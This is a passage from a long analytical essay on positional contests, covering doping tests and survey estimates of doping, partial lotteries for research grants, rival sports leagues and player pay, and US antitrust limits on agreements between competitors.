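Under strict liability, an athlete is responsible for any banned substance in their sample, however it got there. Anti-doping bodies could rarely prove what an athlete intended, so without this rule many positive tests would lead to no penalty. A first offence can bring a four-year ban, which athletes may shorten by showing that they were not significantly at fault. But the rule can also punish someone who took a contaminated supplement. This is unfair, and it can weaken deterrence, because athletes have less reason to obey a rule if they may be punished anyway. Coe and Vaynman note the same problem with false alarms in arms control.

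### How many athletes dope?

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 1% to 2% of the samples WADA oversees each year test positive. Studies based on the biological passport suggest that the rate of doping is about 14%. The researchers sought a better estimate by surveying 2,167 athletes at two 2011 events, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

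The survey let athletes admit to doping without exposing themselves. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question an athlete was answering, but the researchers could work out the overall rate. Of 900 athletes, for example, about 300 would get the birthday question and about 150 of them would say yes. If 411 of the 900 said yes, about 261 of the 600 who got the doping question must have admitted to it, or 43.5%.

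The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that an estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships had doped, while 0.5% of the tests there were positive. At the Pan-Arab Games, the estimate was 57.1%, and 3.6% of the tests were positive.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) gives much lower estimates from a second survey method used at the same events. Athletes saw five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so athletes who had not doped should have reported two on average. At the World Championships the average was 1.8, which would imply that fewer than zero athletes had doped. Petróczi and colleagues concluded that about a third of the athletes had not followed the instructions, and adjusted their estimate to allow for this.

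In a reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) suggest that some athletes lost count because they had to add up the true statements in their heads. If so, the same data yield much higher estimates of doping.

| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Ulrich and colleagues, main estimate | 43.6% | 57.1% |
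| Ulrich and colleagues, lower limit after checks | 30% | 45% |
| Petróczi and colleagues, counting method | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Ulrich and colleagues, same counts reanalysed | 36.7% | 39.9% |

A control question about dietary supplements supports the higher doping estimates. The birthday method found that 70% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games had used supplements, in line with other research, while Petróczi and colleagues' counting method found 8.6%. But the main estimates may be too high. Most of the 19 earlier studies that Petróczi and colleagues reviewed put doping between 0% and 25%, although Ulrich and colleagues reply that many covered less competitive events. Careless answers also push the birthday method's estimate towards 50%. If 20% of athletes had doped and 30% of all athletes answered at random, the method would give an estimate of 29%.

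The true rate of doping is disputed, but tests missed much of it. Even the lowest estimates are about three times the rate of positive tests at the Pan-Arab Games and about 40 times the rate at the World Championships. The estimates are for 2011, and anti-doping bodies have since tightened their rules and improved their tests.

### When the inspector cheats

Better tests would not have stopped Russia's doping scheme, because the people running the tests took part in it. In 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, told *The New York Times* how the scheme worked. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer whom WADA asked to investigate, reported that when the laboratory found a banned substance, it told the sports ministry, which decided whether to protect the athlete. If the ministry chose to do so, the laboratory recorded the sample as clean.

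International observers were present at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, so the scheme used a different method there. At night, staff passed samples through a hole in the laboratory wall. Members of Russia's security service opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff replaced the contents with clean urine the athletes had supplied months earlier. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in or benefited from the wider scheme between 2011 and 2015.

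Witnesses revealed doping that the tests had missed. In 2014, Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, described it on German television. Punishing individuals was harder, because the people running the scheme had destroyed much of the evidence. The International Olympic Committee banned dozens of Russian athletes for life, but in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the sanctions on 28 of them for lack of proof. Russia faced restrictions at several Games, but many of its athletes could still compete as neutrals or under another name.

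### A contest without the limit

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, allowed athletes to take drugs that other competitions ban. The organisers said that 38 of the 42 competitors had used substances such as testosterone, growth hormone or EPO, which raises the number of red blood cells. They did not publish doses or say who had taken what (Oetiker 2026, *Enhanced Games enden mit nur einem neuen Weltrekord*).

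Only one athlete, Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the record, and won a $1 million bonus. He also had access to a type of high-tech swimsuit that ordinary competitions ban, so it is unclear how much the drugs contributed. Twelve swimmers and weightlifters set personal bests.

Some winners at the Enhanced Games said they had not doped. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, after predicting that someone would destroy Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 (Los Angeles Times, *Enhanced Games’ juiced athletes fizzle, break few records in Las Vegas*, 2026). Kerley's personal best was 9.76 (Mata, *Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026). The winner of the women's 100 metres also said she was not doping, and her time would not have got her through the heats at the 2025 World Championships.

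These results are poor evidence that doping does little. The fields were small, most of the world's best athletes stayed away, and nobody randomly assigned the drugs. They do suggest that permission to dope is not enough to attract a field that can match the Olympics, though money might be enough. First place in each event paid $250,000, far more than most Olympic athletes can expect. The swimmer Hunter Armstrong says that eight members of the US national team, including Olympic champions, asked him how to enter the next Enhanced Games (Stewart 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*).

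### Does the penalty outweigh the gain?

Arms inspectors usually count objects that last for years, so if they miss a new missile silo in satellite images in March, they can still find it in June. Doping testers look for traces that may last only days. A urine test done a week too late may miss the drug, although the biological passport or a witness might still reveal the doping.

The figures from the 2011 World Championships show how little a single test deters. If 43.6% of the athletes had doped and 0.5% tested positive, roughly one doper in 87 was caught. At the lower estimate of 21.2%, it was one in 42. To be deterred, an athlete would then have to lose at least 42 times as much from a ban as they gained from doping. This comparison is rough, because the survey covered a whole year and many athletes may have stopped doping before the event. Repeated tests reduce the penalty needed. If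 each one catches 2% of dopers, ten independent tests catch 18%, and the loss from a ban needs to be only about five and a half times the gain.

A champion may well lose that much from a four-year ban. An athlete who would never reach a final without drugs, or who is about to retire, loses much less. If the Enhanced Games keep paying large prizes, athletes who can earn a living there will also lose less from a ban.

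States that sign an arms treaty mostly inspect each other. Each has reason to look hard for the other's breaches, but also to spy. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could solve this by reporting only whether a state had complied, provided that both sides trusted it. Sport already relies on third parties, and drug tests carry no risk of exposing military secrets. But a national anti-doping agency may be reluctant to catch its own country's medallists, as Russia's was. The FIA has a simpler task in Formula One because a team's financial records remain available, so it can take months to audit them.

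## Can a threshold and a lottery replace a ranking contest?

In a partial lottery, the organiser sets a quality standard and draws the winners at random from the applicants who meet it. Effort beyond the standard does not improve anyone's chances, so nobody has to check how hard applicants work. Research funders in several countries use such lotteries, which appear to attract a wider range of applicants. However, there is little evidence that they save effort overall, and AI writing tools are making the standard easier to reach.

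### Ten grants and 100 applicants

Suppose 100 researchers want ten grants. The best project is worth 100 days of ordinary research, the next best 99, and so on down to 1. A panel ranks the proposals accurately, and stronger proposals take longer to write. The researcher in 11th place would spend up to 90 days on a proposal to win a grant, so the top ten must each spend 90 days on theirs to stay ahead. Together they give up 900 days of research for projects worth 955 days.

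Now suppose the best 30 proposals qualify for a draw. The researcher in 31st place has a project worth 70 days, so a one in three chance of funding is worth about 23 days. Each of the top 30 must therefore spend about 23 days to keep their place. The average value of the funded projects falls, but effort falls by more. Much of the contest remains because applicants now compete for a place among the 30.

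A fixed standard ends that competition, because one good proposal no longer pushes another below the cutoff. If the standard takes ten days to meet, 50 researchers find it worth applying, and each has a one in five chance of winning. Even an applicant who wants the best possible odds has no reason to do more than meet the standard, so a satisficing agent is at no disadvantage.

| | Applicants with a chance | Days each spends | Total days spent | Expected value of ten projects | Net gain |
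|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking contest | 10 | 90 | 900 | 955 | 55 |
| Draw among the best 30 | 30 | 23.3 | 700 | 855 | 155 |
| Draw among all who meet a ten-day standard | 50 | 10 | 500 | 755 | 255 |
| Draw among everyone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 505 | 505 |

The lottery among all applicants is the best option here only because most of the projects have some value. If the bottom 70 were worthless, it would waste seven of the ten grants on average, and a light screen would easily be worth the effort.

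### When proposals cost more than the science is worth

The example simplifies a model from *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019). In the full model, better ideas are easier to turn into strong proposals, writing a proposal improves the idea slightly, and reviewers make mistakes. The model takes the value of the funded science and subtracts the value of the science that researchers give up while writing proposals.

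Its main result is that a lottery's net gain per grant depends on the share of applicants who qualify, not on the number of grants. In the example, drawing ten winners from 30 gives a net gain of 15.5 days per grant, the same as a ranking contest that funds all 30. A ranking contest becomes less efficient as money gets scarce, but a lottery does not if the share of applicants who qualify stays the same.

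Researchers also want grants for promotion and prestige. If these are worth another 20 days to each winner, the top ten each spend 110 days on their proposals. The total of 1,100 exceeds the 955 that the projects are worth, so science would be better off without the programme. The draw among 30 would also produce a net loss, but of 45 days instead of 145.

Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the model, not to fit data, and they leave out reviewers' time and the reuse of rejected proposals. They support the model with two anecdotes. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application, but researchers spent more time on proposals. A two-stage process at the US National Science Foundation did not meaningfully reduce applicants' total work. Both cases fit the idea that effort depends on the value and number of grants, regardless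 of the application's format.

### What funders found when they drew lots

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013, according to Barnett, Blakely and colleagues in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. The British Academy began drawing lots in 2022 for its small grants, which offer £10,000 for work in the humanities and social sciences. Its reviewers now decide only whether each application is good enough, rather than scoring it, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)*.

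Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and about 60% pass the threshold, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Deciding yes or no is quicker than scoring, but reviewers now have almost twice as many applications to judge. The academy also hoped to save applicants time, but as a group they spend more than before unless the average application now takes about 45% less work.

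Researchers of Asian heritage submitted 13% of applications before the trial and 19% during it, while their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. The gap stayed at two percentage points, which suggests that the lottery mainly changed who applied. But *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) gives interim figures for all non-white applicants, and there the gap shrank from six points to one.

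A lottery cannot correct bias in how its entrants are chosen. UKRI (2025), Britain's main public research funder, found some evidence that a partial lottery for environmental research was less biased than earlier schemes, but the difference was small and depended strongly on the particular draws. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* concludes from trials and simulations that there is not enough evidence to call partial randomisation highly effective.

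The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties. In the foundation's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the president of its research council says this will affect very few applications, all close to the funding line. Drawing lots spares the panel some arbitrary choices, but applicants still have a strong incentive to aim well above the line.

A German foundation for higher education instead held the draw before anyone wrote a full proposal. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 and eventually funded 152 projects. Applicants surveyed for *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reported spending about 11 hours on an outline, including collaborators' time, and about 72 on a full proposal.

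Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million, 68% less than if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. The comparison relies on applicants' predictions of whether they would have written a full proposal, and people may overestimate their willingness to do 72 hours' work. At the reported averages, the outlines took about 65,000 hours in all, roughly twice as long as the 461 full proposals that followed.

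Women received 47% of the grants in 2024, up from 38% in 2022. The 2022 round considered applications first come, first served, so the increase does not show how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

### Lotteries for medical school and work visas

For decades the Netherlands admitted medical students through a lottery weighted by school grades. It abolished the lottery in 2017 in favour of selection by universities, but since 2023 universities have been free to use one again. Some critics complained that outstanding pupils could lose the lottery, while others worried that selection favoured applicants with the money and connections to prepare for it.

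The United States has recently moved away from an equal-chance lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers for skilled jobs. The law allows 85,000 a year, and demand usually exceeds that. According to Employer Law Report's *New Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026), each worker entered the old draw once, no matter how many employers registered them. Without that rule, employers could improve a worker's odds by filing more registrations.

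A rule from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2025) now favours higher-paid workers in the H-1B visa lottery. The government sorts jobs into four wage levels, and a worker gets one entry at the lowest level and four at the highest. Particle.news' *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027* cites a law firm's estimate that the chance of selection would be about 31% at the second level, 46% at the third and 61% at the fourth. The National Law Review reports that the government has completed the first weighted draw, for jobs starting from October 2026.

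The new system partly revives the contest. An employer whose offer falls just short of the third level can pay slightly more and raise the worker's chances by half. The extra pay goes to the worker, so it is not wasted like days spent on a losing proposal. But the levels depend on occupation and location, so employers may also look for a job description under which the same salary ranks higher.

### When AI makes applications cheap

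Suppose an AI tool cuts the work of meeting the ten-day standard to one day. In the earlier example, 91 researchers would then apply instead of 50. They would spend less time in total, but the standard would screen out hardly anyone, and reviewers would have 91 proposals to read.

Something similar may have happened to the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that about 20% of proposals used to score below the 70% quality threshold, but only about 5% now do. The change coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though this does not prove that the tools caused it. Bulla and Mikula argue that reviewers can no longer rank so many polished proposals and that funders should consider lotteries. But if 95% of proposals pass the threshold, a lottery among those that pass would include almost every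 proposal, so funders would also need a standard that good writing alone cannot meet.

When applications take little work, researchers also have an incentive to submit more of them. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* calls this the Scientist's Dilemma, after the prisoner's dilemma that Schelling saw in hockey players' decisions about wearing helmets. A lottery that counted every proposal as a separate entry would make the problem worse.

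The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded with a cap on applications. The NIH (2025) says that large numbers of applications from one investigator may unfairly strain its review process. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six a year from each investigator, with exceptions for training and conference grants, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. It also refuses applications substantially written by AI. The cap is much easier to enforce than the rule on AI writing, since the NIH only has to count applications. Few investigators had averaged more than six a year, so the cap mainly stops extreme cases.

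Machine-learning conferences face a larger surge in submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. For 2027, another conference, ICLR, allows each author at most 20 papers. This cap affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before. Authors who have never published at a major conference may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that this rule gives established researchers a reason to hand out "gift authorships" on work they did not do.

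Arbuzov and colleagues simulated these limits in a model based on experiments at NeurIPS. The newcomers' rule saved only about 4% of reviewers' time. A much stricter cap of two papers for each lead author saved 24%, but it kept out about 6% of the best papers. They propose instead that reviewers rank short summaries first and read only the finalists in full. This did better in the simulation, partly because of untested assumptions about how well people judge summaries.

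A fee could screen applicants without wasting their time. In the example with the AI tool, a fee worth nine days of research would bring the number of applicants back to 50, and the funder could spend the money on science. But a large laboratory could easily pay a fee that kept out a researcher with no budget.

### Should chance decide between good applicants?

A lottery can reject an outstanding proposal and fund one that barely qualified. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that a funder should never support a proposal while turning down one that is clearly better. Funders can avoid most such cases by accepting the best proposals outright and drawing lots only among those in the middle. But this again gives applicants a reason to compete for the top group. Gross and Bergstrom find that a lottery with several tiers, each with different odds,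 wastes less effort than a ranking contest but more than a simple lottery.

Defenders of lotteries reply that rankings already depend heavily on luck. *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) argues that review panels cannot reliably identify the best proposals and that bias influences their decisions. NeurIPS tested the consistency of its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending some papers to two independent committees. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three-quarters of the first's choices. Reviewers' judgments therefore contain information, and a lottery among all the acceptable papers would discard some of it.

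In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe asks how close scores should be before a funder uses a lottery. If a difference of 0.2 marks means nothing, he writes, a funder could say the same about one mark or ten. Measuring how much reviewers disagree partly answers this, because a funder can then limit the lottery to applications whose order another set of reviewers might easily have reversed. With more reviewers, fewer applications would need a lottery. In the UK Metascience Unit's data, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, but funders already struggle to find enough reviewers.

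Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery,"* say government agencies are reluctant to acknowledge that peer review cannot reliably rank applications. Applicants are divided. In the German survey, 49.6% preferred the lottery-first system and 47.8% the conventional one, but only 35% thought the lottery fairer. Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, sees one advantage for applicants who lose the draw, because they can tell their universities that they passed the quality test and were merely unlucky.

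## How do rival leagues undo limits on pay?

A limit on pay keeps players' earnings below what they would be worth to an employer not bound by it, so a new league can hire them away by offering more. Most new leagues have failed, but they forced established leagues to pay more while they lasted. In early baseball, pay fell back when a rival league ended and left players with only one possible employer, but in most later cases it did not.

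### The gap a new league can offer

Suppose a league's rules hold a star's pay to $2 million a year, and a new league expects him to bring in $5 million. He would need an extra $1 million a year to make up for leaving famous competitions and for the risk that the new league collapses. Any offer between $3 million and $5 million would therefore make him better off and leave the new league a profit.

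The established league can close this gap by raising his pay or by banning players who leave. It can also make him worth less to the new league, for example by tying up the best stadiums and television slots. The table shows each response, in millions of dollars a year.

| Established league's response | Star's current pay | His cost of moving | Lowest offer that tempts him | His worth to the new league | Room for a deal |
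|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Doubles his pay | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Threatens a ban | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ties up stadiums and television | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Raising pay costs the established league $2 million a year for each star. Banning players who join the rival costs nothing if nobody leaves, but once stars have left, the ban also stops the league's own spectators from seeing them play in its games. Merging with the rival or buying it out leaves players with one employer again, which may let the league cut pay back to $2 million.

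A new league usually loses money on its early signings, because few spectators will pay to watch one star play against unknowns. If he is worth only $1 million until others join him, the league loses at least $2 million a year on him until they do. It therefore needs a backer who can bear losses. A backer willing to lose money indefinitely can outbid any of the responses in the table.

### The Federal League

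Early baseball clubs limited pay with the reserve clause, which let them keep a player after his contract ended. In testimony quoted in SABR's *Anatomy of a Murder*, the veteran manager Ned Hanlon said that a player who rejected his club's terms could go without professional work "for year after year". *The introduction of the reserve clause in Major League Baseball* (2020) estimates that average real pay in its sample fell by 6% to 9% once the clause became binding in the 1880s.

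The reserve clause did not bind clubs outside the established leagues. According to Ryczek's *Competition, war, and scandal*, the Federal League, which competed with those leagues in 1914 and 1915, announced that it would respect current contracts but ignore the clause. Its owners spent their own money, and theScore's *How a third major league introduced labor relations to owners and players* describes how one of them, Charles Weeghman, signed the former Chicago Cubs star Joe Tinker for $36,000 over three years. A bonding company guaranteed the full amount in case the league folded, which removed much of the risk of moving.

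The established clubs had to raise their own offers. In December 1915 they paid most of the Federal owners to close the league, and they let Weeghman buy the Cubs. The following spring the Boston Red Sox tried to cut the pay of their star Tris Speaker by about half, and traded him when he refused.

Wooten (2026) reports in *LIV Golf Joins a Long List of Leagues* that salaries in general returned to their earlier level. The same thing had happened before. In *Monopsony and Competition*, Bradbury (2017) found that baseball salaries from 1880 to 1919 rose when rival leagues entered, more so after 1900. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* adds that pay always dropped sharply when the dominant league bought out or absorbed its rival. These drops are good evidence that competition for players had raised pay, because baseball's growing popularity could explain only the increases.

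### Basketball and hockey in the 1970s

The American Basketball Association (ABA) challenged the NBA from 1967 to 1976, and the World Hockey Association (WHA) challenged the NHL from 1972 to 1979. Team owners funded both new leagues. In 1972 Bobby Hull, the Chicago star who had blamed vanity for players not wearing helmets, joined the WHA's Winnipeg team for about $2.75 million over ten years. The other WHA teams contributed to his signing bonus because his arrival made the league more credible. Hull was left off Canada's team for that year's series against the Soviet Union because only NHL players were eligible.

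Wooten reports that average pay rose from about $20,000 to $143,000 in the NBA after the ABA formed, and from about $25,000 to $96,000 in the NHL after the WHA did. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, but US consumer prices rose by less than 80% during either rivalry, so most of each increase was real.

Both contests ended when the older league admitted four of its rival's teams. The NBA had wanted a merger much earlier, but its players sued in 1970 and delayed it until 1976. The settlement that year gave them free agency, so NBA teams still had to bid against one another for players.

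Pay did not fall back in either sport. Wooten warns that free agency arrived at about the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The two leagues later limited pay again, this time through salary caps.

### World Series Cricket

Kerry Packer, who owned Australia's Channel Nine, started a rival cricket competition because he wanted television rights. In 1976 he offered A$1.5 million for three years of Australia's home Test matches, the five-day games between national teams. The Australian Cricket Board instead stayed with the public broadcaster, which paid far less. Packer then secretly signed dozens of the world's best players, whom national boards had paid little, and launched World Series Cricket in 1977.

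Cricket's authorities tried to ban the players from official matches, but an English court ruled the bans unlawful that November. The boards also raised pay. England's players had earned about £200 for each Test match, and money from a new sponsor raised that to £1,000.

Packer could not use most of the traditional grounds in his first season, so he rented football stadiums, where his staff installed pitches grown elsewhere. Crowds were small. In the second season he gained access to the Sydney Cricket Ground, where more than 40,000 people came to a match under floodlights.

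In 1979 the Australian board gave Channel Nine the television rights and Packer closed his competition. He made his money from broadcasting, so he did not need to keep the league going. The national boards were again the only employers in international cricket, but England's match fee stayed well above its old level.

### LIV Golf

The PGA Tour, the main men's golf circuit in the United States, has traditionally paid golfers according to their results, so a star who attracts viewers could earn little when he played badly. The tour has no salary cap, but it does restrict where its members may play. These policies created an opportunity for a rival, LIV Golf, which Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) financed from its launch in June 2022.

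LIV Golf paid large guaranteed fees, reportedly $200 million to Phil Mickelson and $150 million to Dustin Johnson, according to Nemzeti Sport's *Az ötmilliárd dolláros tévedés* (2026). The PGA Tour banned everyone who joined. LIV events also carried no world ranking points until recently, so the longer players stayed away from the PGA Tour, the harder it became for those who had never won a major, one of golf's four most prestigious tournaments, to qualify for one.

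The PGA Tour also paid more to players who stayed. It introduced tournaments with $20 million in prize money, and in 2024 it agreed a $3 billion investment from a group of US sports-team owners that gave players shares in the business. EssentiallySports' *‘A Lot of Sleepless Nights’* quotes Tiger Woods, who sits on the tour's board, as saying that without LIV the changes would probably have been smaller and "definitely not as fast".

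In June 2023 the PGA Tour, its European counterpart and the PIF announced a framework agreement to combine their businesses. Political and antitrust concerns delayed a final contract, and the three never signed one. LIV meanwhile lost an estimated $500 million to $600 million a year, according to CBS Sports' *Saudi Arabia to pull LIV Golf funding after 2026 season*.

The PIF announced in April 2026 that it would stop funding LIV Golf after the 2026 season. It said in a statement that the investment LIV needed no longer fitted its strategy (Sports Illustrated, *Why the Saudi PIF Is Done With LIV Golf*). Choi (2026) puts the fund's equity investment at about $5 billion and reports that LIV was still years from making a profit (*LIV Golf files bankruptcy plan and sets sight on January liquidation*).

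LIV filed for bankruptcy protection on 8 September. An investment firm, BC Partners Credit, pledged $300 million for a cheaper league in 2027 if enough leading players signed up. Daily Sabah's *LIV Golf faces final putt as Saudi-backed project collapses* reports that Jon Rahm, Sergio Garcia and others did not sign up. The head of the European tour had warned in October that anyone who joined the new league could not apply for membership of the tour. On 5 November LIV told the court that it would close.

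On 24 November the judge let LIV ask creditors to vote on its wind-down plan (Wittenberg, 2026, *LIV Golf Gets OK To Poll Creditors On Ch. 11 Wind-Down Plan*). LIV has proposed a final hearing for 7 January 2027. To leave his contract, Rahm gave up about $100 million that LIV reportedly owed him. Unsecured creditors claim more than $100 million, but EssentiallySports' *'Desperate Fishing Expedition'* reports that the plan sets aside only $2 million for them. Their committee has demanded documents from the PGA Tour about its dealings with LIV and the PIF. The tour calls the demand baseless.

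### Who can return to the PGA Tour?

The PGA Tour still bans players for a year after their last LIV event. For those who finished the 2026 season, the ban would end on 24 August 2027, according to KSL's *The road for LIV Golf players to return remains under construction*. Some PGA Tour members would let the players back immediately, while others want large fines.

Brooks Koepka returned to the PGA Tour in January 2026, before LIV collapsed, under a scheme that closed within weeks. He lost the right to player shares for five years. UA.News' *PGA Tour has no LIV Golf return program planned for 2027* says this could cost him $50 million to $85 million. Rahm and Bryson DeChambeau could have applied too, but stayed with LIV. The tour's chief executive, Brian Rolapp, said in November that he had no similar scheme planned for 2027 and hoped to say more early in the new year.

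The European tour has been more welcoming. Rediff's *LIV Golf's Demise Leaves Players In Limbo* (2026) reports that the tour invited nine former LIV players, including Johnson, to tournaments that needed more stars. Many others received no offer. The European tour is allied with the PGA Tour, but it has more to gain from famous players whom the PGA Tour excludes.

Prize money has not fallen since LIV collapsed. Golf Monthly's *Bumper Year For PGA Tour Breaks $1 Billion Barrier* reports that sponsorship income rose by 14% in 2026 and that the tour plans 24 tournaments with $20 million in prizes from 2028. It is too early to tell whether the increase will last, because the tour settled these plans while LIV was still operating.

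### A cap that fell without a rival league

English football limited players' wages for 60 years without facing a rival league at home. The Football League introduced a maximum of £4 a week in 1901, and by 1958 the limit was £20 during the season and £17 in summer. Clubs could also block a player from joining another English club after his contract ended. A few stars went abroad, such as John Charles, who left Leeds United for Juventus in 1957, but most players had no offers from foreign clubs.

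The players' union, led by Jimmy Hill, threatened to strike in January 1961, and the League abolished the maximum wage. Fulham soon paid its captain, Johnny Haynes, £100 a week. The players did not need to find a better employer for the threat to work, because a strike would have stopped every club's matches at once. Some clubs had also been secretly paying above the limit, which suggests they already thought their best players were worth more.

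### Why most rivals failed

Wooten lists 13 challengers to the main North American leagues in baseball, American football, basketball and hockey. Two merged fully with the established league, three had some of their teams absorbed, and seven collapsed. The remaining one, baseball's Continental League, never played a game. FanGraphs' *A Federal Case* recounts how the established leagues undercut it by adding teams of their own.

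Wooten attributes most failures to the cost of hiring players, because the established league already has most of the best ones under contract. The United States Football League (USFL), launched in 1983, spent heavily on college stars. Its owners then decided to move the season from spring to autumn and compete directly with the NFL, partly because they hoped to force a merger. The USFL won an antitrust lawsuit against the NFL but received only $3 in damages, and it never played an autumn season.

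*Fate and the Federal League* (Ruzzo, 2013) questions the usual view that the Federal League was doomed from the start. Even when a rival league does not last, its backer may count a merger or a buyout as success, as Packer could when he obtained his television rights.

Broadcasting is a major obstacle for a new league. LIV had no television contract in its first year and had to pay to produce its own coverage, whereas Packer could show his matches on his own channel. Established leagues also have competitions that players have wanted to win since childhood. The golfer Rory McIlroy said in 2022 that history and tradition motivated him, not money. A new league has to pay such players extra, and may still fail to attract them.

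Sharing revenue with players protects an established league by leaving a rival less room to outbid it. If a league takes in $9 billion and pays half to its players, a rival with $3 billion cannot match that $4.5 billion even if it pays out all its revenue. It can still outbid the league for a few stars, especially if a cap on each team or player holds their pay down. The PGA Tour's player shares also make leaving more expensive, since a golfer who leaves for a rival can lose them, as Koepka did.

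## When may competitors lawfully agree to limit a contest?

In the United States, an agreement between competitors to end a rivalry can be a crime even if the rivalry is wasteful. Courts mainly allow competitors to limit a contest when they need the limits to offer a product at all, as sports leagues do, or when employers have bargained over the limits with a union. European law also allows limits that serve some public aims, such as keeping sport free of doping. The same rules apply to AI companies that want to agree to slow their race.

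### Why a pact looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every agreement "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade somehow, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Sabin (2007) explains in *Antitrust and positional arms races* how courts decide which restraints are unreasonable. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output are among those that are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, and consider whether a milder restriction would achieve the same benefits.

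An agreement to limit a positional contest is often an agreement to produce or offer less, which puts it close to the per se category. Such agreements are suspect because rivals save money by ending any contest, useful or not. Suppose two firms each spend 20 trying to take the other's customers, and their efforts cancel out. Agreeing to stop saves them 40 in total, but the effect on everyone else depends on what they were spending the money on.

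| What the firms compete on | Firms' saving | Customers' loss | Other people's loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising that tells customers nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Lower prices | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaner exhaust fumes | 40 | 0 | 60 | −20 |

The second row makes the pact look better than it is, because higher prices also lead some customers to buy less. To the firms, all three contests look like the same waste.

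### Engineers who blamed competition

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let competitors argue that their rivalry was harmful. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court answered that the rule of reason does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and that only Congress could make an exception because Congress had decided in favour of competition.

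Robert Frank's argument that some competition is wasteful may persuade a legislature, but after this ruling competitors cannot use it as a defence in court.

### Rivals who need each other

Sports leagues have more freedom than most other businesses to limit competition, because a team can't stage a match alone. Rascher and Schwarz, in *Competitive Balance in Sports*, cite the economist Walter Neale's point that the New York Yankees earn more when their opponents are good. Coca-Cola, by contrast, might benefit if Pepsi disappeared.

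The Supreme Court accepted this difference in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most US college sport, had limited how many football games each college could televise. Such a limit would be illegal per se in most industries, but the Court applied the rule of reason because a sport cannot exist unless rivals agree on some rules.

The NCAA still lost. Its plan reduced the number of televised games and raised their price. The NCAA said the plan kept teams evenly matched, but the plan did not limit what colleges spent on football, so a rich college could still outspend the others with money from other sources.

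Courts have since asked for evidence that a limit makes results more even. In a case brought by the former college basketball player Ed O'Bannon, the trial judge found that the NCAA's restrictions on paying athletes did not make results more even. Rascher and Schwarz add that more even results count in a limit's favour only if they make the sport more attractive to customers, and research on that is mixed. Both have a stake in the question, since Rascher testified for the players in a later case against the NCAA and Schwarz co-founded a college basketball league that planned to pay its players.

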